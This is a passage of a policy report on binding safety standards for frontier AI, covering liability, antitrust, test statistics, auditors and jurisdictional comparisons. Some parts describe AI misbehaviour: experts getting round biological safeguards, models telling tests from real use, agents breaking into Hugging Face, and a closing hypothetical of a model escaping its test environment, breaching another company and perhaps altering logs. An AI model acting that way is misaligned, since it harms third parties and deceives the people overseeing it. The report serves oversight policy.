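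Liability is also a much weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a company with $200 billion to lose saves only $200 million in expected damages and would do better financially to skip it. The largest technology companies are worth enough to pay most of the damages, but the smaller developers that an exemption would leave outside the binding rules are not.

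In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A court could then punish a near miss while the company could still pay. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that stood to lose billions would have a strong reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones.

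Insurers would probably cover only a small part of a catastrophe, though. The owner of an American nuclear reactor has to buy $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer for one site, and the industry shares a pool for larger losses. The owner also needs a government licence. Liability for AI seems likely to work the same way, as a useful addition to safety rules. It would be most effective for accidents that a court can trace and a company can afford, and least effective for a pathogen made with an anonymous copy of an open-weight model.

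### Critics who want development to stop

Another group opposes a common standard because it would permit too much. In a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. For people who hold this view, setting a safety standard for ever more capable models comes close to regulating a product that nobody should be making.

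A model that passes an official test becomes easier to sell, and its developer can cite the result to argue against stricter rules. A standards body funded by developers would also have little reason to conclude that its members should stop. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst Kahn quotes, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry set on racing ahead.

The weakness of this position is that development has continued without any standard to legitimise it. In 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed and no developer paused. A stop would also need much of what a standard needs, including agreed danger levels and inspectors who can tell whether a company has stopped. These critics are right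 to insist that a standard include a result that ends development.

### When competitors may write a standard together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the justification. Anyone who wins damages in an antitrust suit receives three times the loss.

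Standards help buyers compare products, so courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. But a standard is also an agreement not to sell certain products, and companies can abuse it. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) began when the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, in a code that many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390.

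The largest steel conduit maker argued that its effort to sway the association's vote was a kind of lobbying, because governments adopt the association's code. American law protects companies that lobby a legislature together, even to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to lobbying a private association whose members had a financial interest in the vote. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, so open membership alone had not kept the process fair. A frontier AI body would need to limit how many votes any one interest can hold.

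The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives some standards bodies partial antitrust protection. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work, it owes only actual damages, not triple, and courts must apply the rule of reason to its standard-setting. To qualify, a body must meet much the same conditions as those whose standards federal agencies prefer, so one run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not be balanced enough. Even if it did qualify, the three companies would still face triple damages, because the act doesn't protect the companies that take part.

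An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk than a shared test. If three companies publish a common method for measuring biological risk and each decides alone what to do with the result, they face little legal risk. If they promise each other not to release any model that fails, they have agreed to limit output under certain conditions. Felstead argues that a court could treat a formal agreement to pause development as illegal per se. A safer design would have each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

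Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not customers. But the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

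### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. He wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably that day. Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

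Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to a July statement signed by senior employees of several leading developers. The plaintiffs object to a private deal between the companies, but they accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or even an exemption.

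The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly approve of the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and the public evidence looks thin. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

### Exemption, guidance or statute

Before the suit, companies had asked for more legal certainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing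 how to counter distillation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the companies' requests suggest.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about specified dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay training or release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could still ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase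 the overall danger.

These are real limits, but the bill has two weak points. It would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so the public might not know that rivals had agreed to hold back a product. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets also applies to the clause on sharing information but not to the one on joint delays. The requirement to act for safety would probably rule out such deals anyway, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

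Officials and critics of the big AI companies were hostile when the companies asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) describe it as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

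In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of those whose views appear in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, and several suggested that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance. One warned of a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

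Guidance would take little effort and might help with information sharing. It would not have stopped the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal agencies say. A safety rule written by the government would do more. As Felstead notes, companies that stop development because a statute requires it are obeying the law, not conspiring. They may also lobby for that statute together. One of the Chamber's experts also favored regulation, opposing any exemption because regulating AI in advance would be better policy. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement among developers, but not a reason for Congress to avoid writing the standard itself.

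## Whether tests can support a binding pass mark

A legislature that writes the standard itself still has to set a pass mark, the test result that decides whether a model is kept off the market. Neither the EU nor any US state had set a numerical pass mark for catastrophic risk by December 2026. Testers can already learn a good deal about what a model can do, but it is much harder to turn their findings into a number that a company must meet and a court can enforce.

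### The six parts of a pass mark

Take a rule meant to stop models from helping novices make biological weapons. A complete version needs six parts, filled in here with invented figures:

1. **The harm.** Someone without scientific training makes a known pathogen and kills more than 50 people with it.
2. **The capability level.** A model is dangerous if it at least doubles the share of novices who can do the laboratory work.
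3. **The test.** Two hundred novices spend eight weeks on comparable work with a harmless organism. Half of them have the model and the internet, and half have only the internet.
4. **The effort to draw out the capability.** The developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, connects it to search and other tools, and gives specialists 200 hours to improve its instructions.
5. **The safety margin.** The model fails if novices do at least 1.5 times as well with it, not twice as well, because criminals will have more time than the participants and better tools will appear after the trial.
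6. **The response.** If the model fails, the developer may not publish its weights. It may offer the model to customers only after outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards.

If a statute leaves out any of these, the company decides it instead. Several of the company frameworks METR compared left out the fourth.

The trial is the expensive part, and it is not very precise. Suppose 10 of the 100 novices without the model succeed, and 15 of the 100 with it. That result puts the model exactly at the limit, but chance could easily produce a gap this small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points worse with the model to 14 points better, so the model might be slightly unhelpful or might more than double the success rate. The trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

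Active Site, a research group, ran a real trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices and the models of the time. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a clear pass and a clear fail under the invented rule.

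The rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a result is inconclusive. In a trial of this size, most models will pass if the regulator has to prove danger, but fail if the developer has to prove safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A law could likewise require stronger safeguards after an inconclusive result, rather than passing or banning the model.

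### Which models to test

Nobody would run an eight-week trial on every model, so a law needs a cheap way to pick out the models that might be dangerous. Most frontier rules use training compute, for which a standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

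Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Developers can calculate this measure before training starts, which is a great advantage, but it becomes less informative as methods improve. Five months after Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. V3 fell below both thresholds, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published.

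Computation after training causes a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from work done after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but no law can count in advance how much computing power users will use. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt. A user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of getting in, although the model's training compute hasn't changed.

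A capability threshold deals with both problems because it is based on what the model can do. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for rules based on capability in September. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a capability threshold can't easily trigger duties that apply during training, such as security against theft. It also gives a developer whose model is near the threshold a reason not to try hard to draw out the model's abilities.

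Revenue is easy to audit, and using it as the measure protects startups, but it doesn't show how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would have no revenue, yet a thief could still steal its model. Spending is a better measure of such a company, though it also indicates little about a particular model.

According to the National Law Review, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the governor had convened, recommends combining a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk when setting thresholds, and updating the thresholds as the technology changes. The simplest workable combination would probably use compute or spending to decide which developers have to run quick tests, and the results to decide which have to pay for a long trial.

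### What a clean test record proves

Testing a model's safeguards involves different statistics from testing its abilities. Suppose testers send a model *n* dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it fails on a share *p* of such requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made the record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

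*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the model fails once. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a popular product, because a model that receives a million dangerous requests a year would give 1,000 harmful answers.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 prompts but may have learned little more than they would have from the original 100. In that case the bound is closer to 3 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000.

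Deliberate attackers break the assumption completely, because they don't send random requests. They look for a method that works, use it again and tell other people about it. A model could refuse all 3,000 test requests and still answer nearly every dangerous question for someone who has found the right way to ask.

A better measure for safeguards is how much work it takes to defeat them. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They had eventually found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. A law could require safeguards to withstand a qualified team for, say, 200 hours. An outsider could check this pass mark, but it would show only that an attack takes a lot of work,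 and a thousand amateurs who each tried for an evening would together put in far more than 200 hours.

### Why test results lose their meaning

A test saturates when leading models score so well that it no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. This has already happened to most of the quick biology tests Anthropic uses. Harder tests may soon saturate too. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio published a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22 percent in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. A law that set its limit at the experts' score would have barred o3 and presumably most leading models since, even though exceeding that score doesn't show that a model could help a novice in a laboratory.

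Different laboratories can also get different results for what looks like the same model. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10 percent. The figures could both have been right, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and probably let it use more computation, and the two sets of problems were not identical. But o3 would have exceeded a legal limit of 20 percent on OpenAI's result and not on Epoch AI's. A statute that names a test therefore also has to specify the model version, tools, computing budget and number of attempts.

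Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Together, these problems make a fixed score a poor basis for a permanent rule. A bad result is still informative, because a trial in which a model helps novices shows that it can. But a pass mark relies on good results, which need careful interpretation.

### Prescribed tests, required outcomes and safety cases

One kind of rule prescribes the test. The developer knows what to do, and an inspector can check that it was done. But companies may fix only what the test measures. In 2012, American insurers introduced a frontal crash test that struck the driver's side of the car, and carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016, the insurers' institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating.

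A rule can instead require an outcome and let the developer decide how to achieve it. For example, it could require the chance that a company's models contribute to a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Such a rule would stay relevant as the technology changed, but nobody could check compliance by testing. Aviation regulators work with even stricter targets. They want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers support claims of meeting that target by combining the known failure rates of individual parts. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so any risk figure given for it would mostly reflect somebody's judgement.

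A safety case brings that judgement into the open. The developer writes a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses in it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965. For the biological example, the argument might run as follows:

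- The developer claims that releasing the model will not significantly increase the risk of a novice making a pathogen.
- It supports this with narrower claims: that few users can get past the safeguards, that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights, and that staff would notice misuse quickly and stop it.
- It gives evidence for each claim, such as the results of 200 hours of expert attacks, and explains why that evidence is enough.
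- The reviewer accepts the case, rejects it or asks for more evidence. If something changes, such as a new method of attack, the developer has to revise the case.

This approach can use imperfect tests because no single score decides the result. But Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger.

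Feakins and colleagues also think AI researchers have borrowed the method's name without enough of its substance. Existing proposals mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. A frontier safety case should therefore start before training, with decisions such as whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. They quote a further objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because having to argue for safety could distort their thinking.

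Safety cases best fit the present state of the science, but they shift the difficulty from testing to reviewing. A regulator that can't tell good arguments from bad ones will approve bad ones. A sensible law would prescribe a few minimum tests, so that no developer could leave out an inconvenient one, and require a safety case that explains the results.

### The supply of independent evaluators

Few people could review such a case. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning the pitfalls. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, in a markup of OpenAI's June blueprint (2026), suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than new private assessors, since there are only about five frontier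 laboratories.

The small number of laboratories also makes private evaluators financially dependent on each one. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one of them. It may depend on developers for the models it uses in its work, too. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate the accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by State Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few evaluators could have paid for that access themselves, though OpenAI's help doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

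A further difficulty is that independent evaluations need specialists in biology, hacking or machine learning to judge whether a model is dangerous. By contrast, an experienced auditor could learn to do much of the work of a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what its framework or the law requires.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California has tried to improve the supply of AI assessors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. McNerney's SB 813 creates a status for "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

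SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. A developer may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads it or does poor work.

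The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a standards commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against state law. The legislature left both out of the final text.

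AB 1405 has more force, but it takes effect later. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Earlier drafts would have started the scheme in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, although a more general conflict-of-interest rule also applies. Covered audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a registered auditor need not know how to test a model for biological risk.

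Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to California creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce had called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber was right that these standards were missing, but someone has to write them, and the two laws give a state agency that job without yet making developers depend on the result.

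Demand for audits is arriving before the criteria. Illinois passed a law in July requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The companies in the September accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before its register opens. Virginia acted shortly before California, enacting a licensing scheme for similar organisations in April 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026).

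Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster and to study whether frontier developers should have to host an independent verifier in their laboratories (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The resulting report in November went much further, recommending safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

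These are still proposals. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, and he planned another order to let agencies start preparing. A new governor takes office in January and will probably decide whether to sign any of the bills that pass. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

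### Duties that could bind now

Whether a duty can bind depends mainly on whether an outsider can tell that a company has broken it.

| Duty | Could it bind in December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes | Several laws and companies already provide models to copy |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if the law lists the events | Words like "critical" leave too much room for argument |
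| Run named tests and give evaluators access | Yes | An inspector can check the work without deciding whether the model is safe |
| Show that safeguards withstand expert attack for a set time | Provisionally | Testers can measure it, but have no agreed number of hours |
| Submit a safety case for approval | Only for a few models | There are too few qualified reviewers |
| Keep help to novices below a fixed biological limit | Not yet | Affordable trials are too imprecise |
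| Stay below a fixed level of loss-of-control risk or self-improvement | No | Researchers have no agreed way to measure either |

Khan considers publication the easiest duty to put into effect, but thinks a law should specify what each report must contain and who settles disputes over redactions. Incident reporting needs similar care. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

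The first numerical capability limit will probably be for hacking. Testers can see whether a model has broken into a system, and they can repeat the test cheaply, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial. The National Security Agency already uses hacking tests to decide which models fall under the June executive order. But defenders need the same skill to find weaknesses in their own systems, so a restricted release, like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos, is often a more sensible response to a high score than a ban.

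For biology, a law could require the test now and set the pass mark later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues similarly see California's present rules as a way to gather evidence for future policy while the state builds its capacity to evaluate models. The danger is that the pass mark is never set. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting a regulator restrict a model when an evaluator finds strong evidence of danger, even without a pass mark. The regulator could rely on expert judgement at first, as courts often do, and replace it with numerical thresholds as the tests improve.

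## Where the existing rules differ

Legislators have mostly enacted the duties that an outsider can check. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all expect large frontier developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report certain accidents. South Korea requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce their risks. China's binding rules deal mainly with the content that AI services show the public.

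The UK has no statute aimed at frontier models, although the government said in 2024 that it would seek binding requirements for the most powerful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent, but it cannot demand access or stop a release.

The three American laws share most of their definitions almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, amending bill, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). New York first passed a rather different text, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewrite on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then drew on both laws for SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

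| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | South Korea AI Basic Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Systems of at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Generative AI services offered to the public, of any size |
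| **Which harms count** | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | As California | As California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Risks to life, safety and basic rights | Mostly unlawful or harmful content, and misuse of data |
| **Documents required** | Safety framework, report at each release, regular summaries of internal-use risk | As California, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Framework and model report for the AI Office, technical documents, summary of training data | Results of risk assessment and mitigation, for the science ministry | Security assessment and algorithm filing, for services that could sway public opinion |
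| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None in the act | None for frontier models; as little as 1 hour for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| **Outside audit** | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 | Code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Optional; a company may assess itself |
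| **Power to stop a release** | None | None, though a developer must file its statement first | None, though a developer must file its statement first | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Regulators can hold up a service before launch |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the cybersecurity law, plus suspension |
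| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 22, 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines | August 15, 2023 for the main generative AI rules |

### Differences in substance

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. None of the three state laws would apply to a company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU, however, would presume that the model poses a systemic risk and require the company to assess its dangers, protect its weights and report serious incidents.

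If the company's next model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the state laws apply in part. The company has to publish some basic facts when it releases the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It does not need a safety framework, because its revenue is too low. It also faces no fine under these laws for hiding an incident, because all three states require every frontier developer to report incidents but penalize only large developers for failing to do so. That looks like an oversight, and it matters most for a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and little revenue.

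These thresholds will cover more companies over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The three US states define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A model that could help someone make a pathogen likely to kill 40 people falls outside the definition in all three, unless it could also seriously injure more people or cause very large property damage. The EU sets no minimum number of casualties. Developers who follow its code must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, and harmful large-scale manipulation of people. An American framework can omit the last. CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than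 any US state does.

The rules differ most in the powers they give officials. SB 53 gives California officials no power to keep a model off the market, even if they find the developer's test results alarming. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, require the company to fix a serious risk, and order the company to withdraw the model.

New York's and Illinois's rules are slightly closer to the EU's than California's are. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pays a share of the programme's cost. Neither statute lets officials refuse a statement because the model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. It is unclear whether a court would also order an unregistered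 model off the market.

The maximum fines differ by orders of magnitude. For a developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties there is fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The American or Korean fine would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to spend $50 million on safeguards, though the prospect of a public lawsuit might.

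New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers would have to supply after an incident. This is an advantage over California that a table of maximum fines doesn't show. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53. It can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, but it cannot add to the list of reportable incidents.

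Illinois is the only one of the six with an unconditional legal requirement for a yearly outside audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. The EU's code calls for qualified outsiders to test the model, which is closer to a safety evaluation, but a developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator.

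### China's pass mark for content

China does use numerical pass marks, but for a different purpose. GB/T 45654, a national standard in force since November 2025, describes how to assess a generative AI service. Testers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, most of them about political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. They draw at least 1,000 questions from it, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

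The standard is formally voluntary, but in practice a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to show regulators an assessment, and the standard indicates what they expect. A legislature can evidently enforce a score when it cares about how a model answers ordinary questions, because testers can easily sample those answers.

A good score gives little information about whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the standard does not require a trial to test this. The main generative AI rules do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public. China's more recent policy documents discuss biological weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance.

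### Differences of wording

Some of the differences that lawyers point out will probably have little practical effect. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten subjects, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" the same ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the California and New York frameworks as identical. New York officials could use the extra words to reject a vague document, but a company can avoid this by writing one detailed framework for all three states. Illinois also asks developers for machine-readable risk summaries, which take little extra work to produce.

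The wording matters more when it determines when a reporting deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company could investigate for two weeks and say that it discovered the incident only at the end. Illinois prevents this by starting its 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's law gives 72 hours from either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. It does not specify which applies if they come on different days, so a careful company would use the earlier one.

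### One escaped model under seven sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, which it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its staff discover that the model left its test environment over the weekend, entered another company's system and copied some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million. The developer has signed the EU's code and does business in all six jurisdictions in the table and in the UK. (Few real companies do, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.)

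**California.** The developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results. Here nobody touched the weights.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The damage is $2 million, and the definition of catastrophic risk starts above $1 billion.
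- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results. It did lose control, but nobody was hurt.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last could apply. No court has interpreted that clause, and it is unclear whether it covers this case. If the model found an open network connection and used it, it may not have deceived anyone. If it altered its logs to hide what it had done, the case for reporting is much stronger. The developer could still argue that this happened during a test, and the state could respond that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of the developer.

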